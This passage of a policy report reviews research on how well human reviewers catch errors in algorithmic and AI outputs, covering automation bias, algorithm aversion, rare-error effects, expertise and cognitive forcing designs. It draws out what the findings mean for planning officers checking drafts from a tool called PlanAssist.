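The journal version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), reaches much the same conclusion. It adds that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, but the overrides did not improve outcomes. For the earlier draft, the researchers interviewed 29 inspection departments, all of which left the final choice to the inspector. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of 36 inspectors never used them.

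Frequent overrides are no more a sign of good review than frequent approvals are. Planning staff who reject most of a tool's suggestions are clearly not rubber-stamping them, but they may be rejecting good ones. The call workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, whereas the inspectors mostly passed over good suggestions.

### Is an algorithm more persuasive than a person?

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, all members of the public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction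 and others that a human expert had.

In all three experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that people followed the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's. We would expect them to do so if they gave algorithms special authority.

The participants may still have followed wrong advice. Suppose that 60% of people follow a misleading prediction from an algorithm, 60% follow the same prediction from an expert, and only 20% would make that choice with no prediction. Comparing the algorithm with the expert would show no effect, but comparing it with no advice would show that the algorithm misled 40% of people. The flight-simulator experiments included a comparison with no advice, which is one reason they found a large automation bias and the Dutch experiments found none.

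Planning authorities need both comparisons because the relevant one depends on what the AI replaces. If a senior officer used to check a junior colleague's draft and now checks PlanAssist's, the Dutch result is mildly reassuring, because the officer may trust the AI's draft no more readily than the colleague's. But if a case officer used to write the assessment from scratch, any error that comes from trusting PlanAssist's draft is a new one.

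### Advice that fits what people already think

The second Dutch experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow automated advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

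The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no civil servants from before the scandal to compare with. Officials may differ from the public in other ways, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about.

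Dutch police officers did follow advice selectively, though the study tested the role of their professional judgement, not ethnic stereotypes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave them recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

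This kind of review can catch an AI's mistakes, but only when the reviewer's intuition is right. If an officer and the system make the same mistake, the officer takes the agreement as confirmation. If the system is right and the officer is wrong, the officer is likely to overrule it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers' discretion could correct faulty AI, but that it also limits how far a fair AI can correct biased officers.

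Real decisions sometimes show similar patterns. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score for each defendant and overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the poverty of a family's neighbourhood didn't seem to affect call workers' willingness to investigate the highest-risk cases. With the tool, the gap between Black and white children also stayed about the same or narrowed slightly.

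For planners, the relevant belief may be about development. Suppose a tool produces 100 faulty drafts, 50 wrongly recommending approval and 50 wrongly recommending refusal. An officer who thinks people should generally be free to extend their homes might correct 40 of the wrong refusals but only 10 of the wrong approvals. The 50% catch rate looks like ordinary inattention, but 40 of the 50 remaining errors are wrong approvals, so neighbours bear most of the harm. An authority would see this pattern only if it counted the two kinds of error separately.

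### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The 1,411 participants worked in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. They weren't public officials, but they were used to making decisions about other people at work.

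The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers in one task and choose whether to repay or keep borrowed money in another. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" in each pair. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that left both out.

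The researchers told people using the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were still just as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair AI.

Professionals who worked without an AI somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. So they failed to remove the AI's bias, and on gender they adopted it in place of their own.

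Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants ignored most of the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

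But ignoring most of the advice doesn't stop the rest from doing harm. Suppose that people choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman 53% of the time on their own. If they ignore the AI in nine choices out of ten and accept its preference for the man in the tenth, they pick the woman about 48% of the time, which reverses the direction of the discrimination. People can easily be averse to an AI's advice and still be influenced by it, so an authority that worried about only one of these problems would miss the other.

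The evidence of selective adherence is weaker here. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. But in their analysis, stated preferences influenced choices about equally with either AI or with none. The simpler reading is that the AI pushed everyone a little in its own direction, whatever they had thought beforehand.

It is also unclear whether participants were trying to correct the bias. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' tests, so participants could benefit from discriminating. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals in follow-up interviews often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A planning officer whose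 employer wants quick approvals may notice an AI error in the applicant's favour but have little reason to correct it.

### Can people tell when a score is unreliable?

Reviewers could rely on a tool more sensibly if they knew when it was likely to be wrong. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in 2019 with members of the public recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial, or whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. They had a short profile of each person and a model's risk score.

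Participants couldn't accurately judge how good the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the score more when it performed better. Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting the score, and although some improved the predictions, none solved this problem. In *Disparate Interactions*, an experiment from the same year, people who saw the score still made worse predictions than the score alone. They also responded to it differently by race, tending to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

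Other experiments outside government have produced similar results. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants failed to identify an algorithm's wrong recommendations or improve on them. Walter argues that authorities should rely on human overseers only where they have been shown to prevent harm. Green (2022) had already criticised policies that require human oversight.

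But Green and Chen's participants had little chance to do well, because they had no training in the work and their profiles contained much the same facts that the model had used. Someone with only the model's information can disagree with it only by weighing the same facts differently, and a statistical model is usually better at that. The experiments are good evidence against relying on an untrained person for oversight. They are weaker evidence about a trained planning officer who has visited the neighbour's garden and may know facts that the model lacks.

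### Why did the call workers do better?

The main reason is probably that the call workers had information separate from the score. They heard the call itself and could open the family's records, which still held the correct history. The score was wrong because the software had failed to retrieve that history. A planning officer with enough time can similarly use the application file, the planning history and a site visit. But an officer who checks a draft only against the tool's own map, or decides a case from the tool's summary without visiting the site, loses much of this advantage.

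Extra information doesn't always improve decisions, though. The restaurant inspectors knew their areas and could see the premises, and the departments the researchers interviewed often gave this as a reason to leave the choice to inspectors. In the pilot, this knowledge didn't help them find more violations. An inspector's hunch that seafood restaurants are dirtier is a prediction, whereas the call workers could look up something that had already happened. Predictions from experience are often worse than a simple average of past results.

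This fits a distinction that De-Arteaga and colleagues make between diagnosis and forecasting. Most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where people could in principle know the right answer, such as whether an engine is on fire, while most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasts of what people will do. Even a good forecasting tool is often wrong, and people who see it fail tend to stop trusting it.

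A planning assessment contains facts, forecasts and judgements. The officer can look up whether a house is in a conservation area, but has to estimate how much traffic a scheme will bring and judge how much a dormer window would harm the street. If planners behave like the people in these studies, they may therefore rely on a draft too much in one paragraph and too little in the next, accepting a wrong statement about a planning constraint and then rewriting a good forecast. Measuring how often officers approve whole reports unchanged would not reveal either mistake, because the report would count as edited.

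The freedom to override a recommendation matters too, as does the effort required. Call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline investigations labelled mandatory, but still declined about a third of them. With an ordinary score, they could disagree by making a different decision. PlanAssist's officers are formally as free as the call workers, but disagreeing takes more of their time because they have to replace several paragraphs of argument that they could otherwise leave alone.

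The form of the advice could also matter. The Allegheny tool showed a score without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the false zeros if the tool had also displayed the data behind the score. But workers might equally have trusted that summary and stopped opening the original records. PlanAssist's officers face this second risk more than the call workers did, because they get a full written case with citations, which seems to contain everything they need. The call workers had to look further than the score to learn what had happened in the family.

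The few known cases of officials checking text from a language model are consistent with this. Staff in Greenwich and Everett caught errors in details they could check, while Kingsland's council passed a polished ordinance that contained mistakes. But these are anecdotes, and nobody counted the errors the officials missed, so we can't tell from them whether officials check drafted text better or worse than they check scores.

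Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias also has individual, motivational and organisational causes, in addition to the design of the software. It is therefore risky to assume that one authority's results will hold at another, even if both use the same tool. A council with experienced staff and manageable caseloads might get results like Allegheny County's, but one with agency staff and a backlog might not.

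Like the call workers in the study, planning officers have, for now, experience of doing the job without the tool. The call workers had learned to read the raw records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started afterwards would do as well, but their data can't answer that. Most of the officers now trying PlanAssist have presumably written plenty of householder reports themselves. A graduate who joins in 2028 may have written very few, and would be checking the tool's assessments without much practice at making them.

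Planning officers are also unlikely to learn about all their mistakes. A restaurant inspector finds out on arrival whether the kitchen is dirty. A planning officer will hear about a refusal the applicant thinks was wrong, because the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. But neighbours in England have no right to appeal against an approval and can only ask a court to rule on whether it was lawful, which is expensive and rare for a loft conversion. An officer could therefore keep accepting a tool's mistaken approvals for years without finding out.

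## Under what conditions do reviewers notice errors or miss them?

Reviewers catch the largest share of errors when errors are common, easy to check and quick to fix. In the experiments below, people caught around four-fifths of the simplest errors, but under worse conditions some groups caught only a fifth. The participants were online workers, radiologists and other doctors, not planning officers, so the percentages won't carry over directly, though the reasons behind them probably apply in a planning office.

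### The effort of correcting an error

Reviewers can usually accept an AI's output with one click, but to reject it they have to find a better answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work discourages reviewers from rejecting outputs. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online research platform and showed each of them ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

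All participants had to mark any wrong figure as incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, whether wrong or right, than people who only had to mark errors. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics.

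Beck and colleagues present this mainly as a warning that extra effort makes people accept an AI's mistakes. It did so by making people readier to approve, and it doesn't seem to have made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. This could still be bad for a planning authority, because a missed material error usually does more harm than a needless edit.

Rewriting part of a PlanAssist draft takes far more effort than the experiment added, so the effect could be much larger with PlanAssist. The effect would also raise the share of reports that officers approve unchanged, so officers in the English trial may have approved some of the 70% to avoid rewriting them.

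The experiment also varied whether participants' first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy either.

Neither result is strong evidence about planning. Participants spent about three and a half minutes on three tables, whereas a planning officer might see hundreds of good drafts before a bad one. The bonus averaged 7.5 pence per person, and planning officers have other reasons to be careful, such as professional pride and the prospect of a complaint. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying their best, in which case more money couldn't help them understand the tables.

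### Attitudes to AI

A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a survey about AI and automation. Their attitudes predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall than those who liked it. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who liked AI.

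But the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. This did little harm to their overall accuracy, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose that sceptics catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 30% of correct outputs, while enthusiasts catch 60% and wrongly reject 20%. If four in seven outputs are wrong, the sceptics judge 70% of outputs correctly and the enthusiasts 69%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptics still judge 70% correctly, but the enthusiasts judge 78%. The sceptics would still catch more errors, but they would also make many more needless changes.

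The experiment suggests that results from keen early users may differ from results elsewhere, though it doesn't show that an authority should choose sceptics as reviewers. The first three councils to try PlanAssist had volunteered. If their officers were also more enthusiastic than average, they may have approved more drafts unchanged than officers in other councils will.

### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for weapons in luggage, hazards on the road and signs of cancer, according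 to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Searchers seem to give up sooner on images where they haven't found anything, and to want stronger evidence before deciding that an odd shape is a target. Some misses are also slips, where people say "nothing there" out of habit and can correct themselves if they get the chance.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. In the combined results, people were much more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare, but rarity had no consistent effect on d′, a measure of their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. There was no significant difference between professionals and novices.

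*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested expert mammographers in a real clinic. They missed 30% of the cancers among their ordinary cases, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common (*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*). The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible, since all six readers of the second set found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight (*Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie).

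The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift, though its comparison was less well controlled. It used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy ones. When radiologists in the study read the same images as a set, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer but also 33% of the healthy ones. Nobody had told them that half the women had cancer, but they seem to have worked it out. They also lacked the earlier images and medical histories that the original radiologists had, which probably explains some of the extra false alarms.

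If reviewers of AI drafts behave like this, they will catch a smaller share of the errors as the tool improves. The number of missed errors is the number of outputs × *p* × (1 − *c*), where *p* is error prevalence and *c* is the catch rate. The table compares two hypothetical versions of a drafting tool, using the mammographers' miss rates of 12% and 30%.

| | Early version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
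| Reports reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error prevalence | 10% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 88% | 70% |
| Faulty reports caught | 880 | 70 |
| Faulty reports missed | 120 | 30 |
| Reports reviewed for each error caught | 11 | 143 |

The improved tool makes a tenth as many errors as the early version, but reviewers miss a larger share of them, so a quarter as many get through. That is still much better for the public. Even if reviewers caught none of the improved tool's errors, 100 faulty reports would get through, fewer than the 120 from the early version. A small improvement could in theory make things worse. A drop in prevalence from 10% to 8% would let more errors through if the catch rate fell below 85%. But Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in people's judgement grows with the change in prevalence, so a two-point change would probably affect reviewers very little.

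The bigger danger is that review feels pointless when errors are rare. An officer who spends 40 minutes on each report would catch one error about every 95 hours of review. Managers might reasonably question the need for so much checking, and might cut it without knowing how many errors still get through.

Particular kinds of error will also be much rarer than errors in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a game who had to look for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A planning tool might make some kind of mistake in one report out of fifty but overlook a scheduled ancient monument in one out of several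 thousand, so an officer could go a whole career without encountering that particular error.

The low-prevalence effect may be weaker in planning than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every search whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Planning officers seldom get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were over-represented, which may have inflated the laboratory estimates. Nobody has tested whether the effect holds for errors in long reports, which officers read instead of scanning. Authorities could try to counteract it by planting errors for officers to find. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* explains that the nearest equivalent in visual search, bursts of frequent targets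 with feedback, also increased false alarms.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Expertise helps, but experts still follow wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that decide what should happen to the patient next. An AI appeared to suggest a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

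| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. When the AI suggested the wrong category, they chose the right one about twice as often as the others did, but they were still wrong more than half the time. There were only five of them, so the exact figure is uncertain.

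The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so we can't tell how they would have done alone. Radiologists often disagree about these categories, and they would have got some of the 12 wrong without AI. The right suggestions probably raised their scores on the other mammograms. The wrong advice therefore caused only part of the drop from 80% to 20%. Still, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated test of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached with no advice.

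The second major experiment used text from a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had deliberately put errors for three of the six patients. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

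Other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. For their reasoning, the group with sound advice scored 85% and the group with flawed advice scored 73%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The group with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 76% for the group with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group must have got about 62% right when the advice was flawed. That is much better than the radiologists did, though some of the doctors may never have opened the bad advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it only compares good advice with bad. Everyone had the training, so we also can't tell whether it helped.

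Some studies find that experts are much harder to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI and only 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 with or without the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports weak or no automation bias in seven studies where experts did tasks that matched their work. It argues that online workers, who want to finish quickly and have no stake in the result, may account for much of the bias in other studies.

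That explanation can't account for the radiologists, who were experts doing something close to their usual job, or for errors in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians still rejected the wrong diagnosis three times out of four, which is much better than the radiologists did with a simulated tool.

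Experience probably helps when it lets reviewers form an opinion independently of the AI. A radiologist with 15 years' practice sees which category an image belongs to almost at once. A senior planning officer may similarly look at the drawings for a two-storey rear extension and know that it will darken the kitchen next door. But the same officer might have no such instinct about flood risk or a policy adopted last month, and would then be little better than a graduate at catching the AI's errors.

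### Workload and time pressure

There is surprisingly little direct evidence that hurried reviewers miss more errors. The physicians' trial was registered with a statement, which MedPath reproduces, that time pressure and fatigue make automation bias worse, but every participant had the same 75 minutes, so the trial couldn't test this. Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and others (2022), who found that people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. They also cite Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) on task difficulty, which influences whether people rely on automation too much or too little.

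In the emissions experiment, the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy. But when the researchers divided participants into four groups by time and adjusted for other differences, slower people were more accurate and let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct figures. A few people who left the page open while they did something else could have hidden the link between time and accuracy in the simple correlation. This doesn't prove that extra time helps, because careful people may just be slower.

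Caruso and colleagues found that visual search experiments with strict time limits did not show a significantly larger prevalence effect than those without. The limits applied to single images and lasted seconds, so the finding provides little evidence about an officer handling 25 open cases, a committee deadline and calls from an applicant's agent.

The Swedish mammography study shows why a shorter reading time isn't proof of worse review. After six weeks, the radiologists read the same images again with an AI's marks and scores. The average time for two radiologists to read an exam fell from 21 seconds to 13. They recalled 75% of the women with cancer, down from 81%, but only 14% of the healthy women, down from 33%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two groups apart, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. But they missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they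 had missed before, a net loss of 23. Whether their review improved overall depends on how many false alarms one would accept to find another cancer.

Whether reviewers catch errors depends a lot on how an authority uses the time that AI saves. A 58% cut in assessment time would let an officer who handles five householder applications a week handle twelve in the same hours. An officer assigned seven would have some spare time to visit a site or follow up something odd. If the authority assigns twelve, any extra time spent on an awkward case has to come from the others, and the easiest way to find it is to spend less time checking drafts that look fine.

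### Wrong numbers and missing policies

People notice some kinds of error more easily than others. Beck and colleagues gave participants figures containing different kinds of error. Participants caught the error 82% of the time when two digits were mixed up, so that the figure didn't appear in the table, and about 77% of the time when the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. When the figure was in the table but broke one of the rules for what counted, they caught it only 31% of the time, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

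To catch the first two kinds of error, people could compare the AI's figure with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand what the figure meant. The participants weren't experts, and their lack of knowledge led them to reject correct figures as well as miss wrong ones. For one company, only 21% accepted the AI's figure, which was right for a technical reason that few of them knew. Planning officers know their own rules much better than the participants knew emissions accounting, so they should do better than 31%, though the order of difficulty may well be the same.

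Suppose a draft report on a loft conversion gives the dormer's height as 2.4 metres when the drawing shows 4.2. An officer who checks the drawing will see the mistake. Now suppose the draft deals clearly with the dormer, the neighbours' daylight and parking but never mentions bats, which are protected and often roost in lofts. There is no wrong sentence to find, so the officer has to remember that the report should cover bats, or work through a separate list of policies. A draft that flows smoothly from one topic to the next gives them no reason to stop and check for omissions.

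Radiologists have a similar problem with cancers that an AI fails to mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small study in which ten readers found a median of 71% of such cancers when working alone and 39% when using the AI. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely with the AI on. Readers did better with the AI when it wrongly marked healthy tissue as suspicious, correctly clearing 39% of these cases compared with 21% when working alone. This was a pilot with an unusually high share of AI errors, but the large drop in detected cancers suggests that errors of omission may be the greater risk when a tool has already gone through the material.

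Fluent writing itself may make people less critical, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A proper test would give reviewers the same mistake in a polished report and in rough notes. The physicians' trial used only one style of advice, so we don't know whether a blunt list of diagnoses would have misled as many doctors.

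There is better evidence that people defer more when checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias rises with the difficulty of verifying an output independently. Longer reports are harder to check. If a draft report contains 80 statements of fact and one is wrong, an officer who checks ten at random has a 12.5% chance of including it. Checking all 80 at two minutes each would take 160 minutes, probably longer than writing the report from scratch. A good officer won't pick at random, but could then consistently miss errors in statements that look safe.

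Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research by Alessa and colleagues, who warn that AI summaries can also shift the framing of a text and so affect how readers see a person or a case. A planning officer who reads in a summary that neighbours "raised some concerns about privacy" may give the objection less weight than one who reads the letter from the woman whose bathroom the new window would overlook.

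Professionals don't always adopt an AI's text, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists. Researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, but couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its report from those of doctors who didn't. These doctors also examined the patients themselves, though, much as the child-welfare call workers heard the calls.

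### When is the pair better than either alone?

A planning authority also needs to know whether an officer with an AI makes better decisions than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread between individual scores.

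People working with AI performed considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a planning officer does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair usually outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

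Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, can't know which of the AI's verdicts to overrule. This fits the evidence on expertise. It also means a planning officer may greatly improve a draft's treatment of design but make its arithmetic somewhat worse.

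Part of the overall shortfall may be a statistical artefact. Both solo scores contain some luck, and choosing the higher one after the experiment tends to favour the luckier one. This would make the pair look slightly worse than it is, but is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for tasks where the AI was better.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers up to October 2026. The results were similar to before, with people using AI doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage,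 and warn that the agents may have made mistakes.

These averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so an authority can't use them to estimate how many material errors its officers will catch. They are a reason to score PlanAssist's drafts before and after officers edit them, to see whether review makes them better or worse. The result may change over time, because officers who are better than today's version may be worse than the 2028 version at some parts of the job, and their habit of correcting it could then start to introduce errors.

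Dividing the work between the person and the AI may avoid some of this. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a fixed division, too few to show a clear benefit. Both findings are correlations, and researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide. A householder application is only partly easy to divide. Software can list the constraints on a site while the officer judges the design, but the officer still has to notice if the list omits a constraint.

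## Which design choices help reviewers catch more errors?

Reviewers usually catch more errors when they form their own view before reading the AI's, or when the software makes its claims much quicker to check. These two design choices are the best tested, but mostly on online workers and students, and apparently never on planning officers. Other choices, such as planting known errors or reassessing a random sample of cases, are most useful for measuring how many errors reviewers miss.

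### Deciding before seeing the draft

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think when making a decision. Hospitals and airlines have long used checklists and required pauses for this. In software, the usual version hides the AI's answer until users have given their own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online workers. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a swap. In a quarter of the photographs, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the wrong one. A planning tool makes a similar mistake if it overlooks a conservation area and recommends approval.

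Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

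Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people lost when they saw wrong advice. The three versions worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with forcing seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%, by a rough calculation from these averages). If an AI were wrong less than a quarter of the time, forcing might slightly lower total accuracy. It could still be worthwhile in planning, because missing a material error does more harm than rejecting correct advice.

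Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that people who first judge a case correctly may change their answer after seeing bad advice. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI gave an assessment that contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right. At the same step, 34% of the group that saw the assessment first were right, which was not significantly different.

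Few people fully adopted the AI's view. Of the 74 who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment. Afterwards, 32 were right, 10 agreed with the AI and 32 chose "medium". A planning officer might similarly intend to refuse an overbearing extension, read a confident case for approving it, and then approve it with a condition.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. The AI was wrong on three cases, and only 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three right. Agudo and colleagues recommend that people decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and somebody else settle disagreements. The final screen may have contributed to the poor results, though, because it asked people to confirm or change the AI's assessment instead of their own. Software that had officers start from their own assessment might do better, but the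 experiments didn't test that.

Other trials of cognitive forcing have also had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, mentions findings that forcing can make automation bias worse and that doctors can suffer from "alert fatigue".

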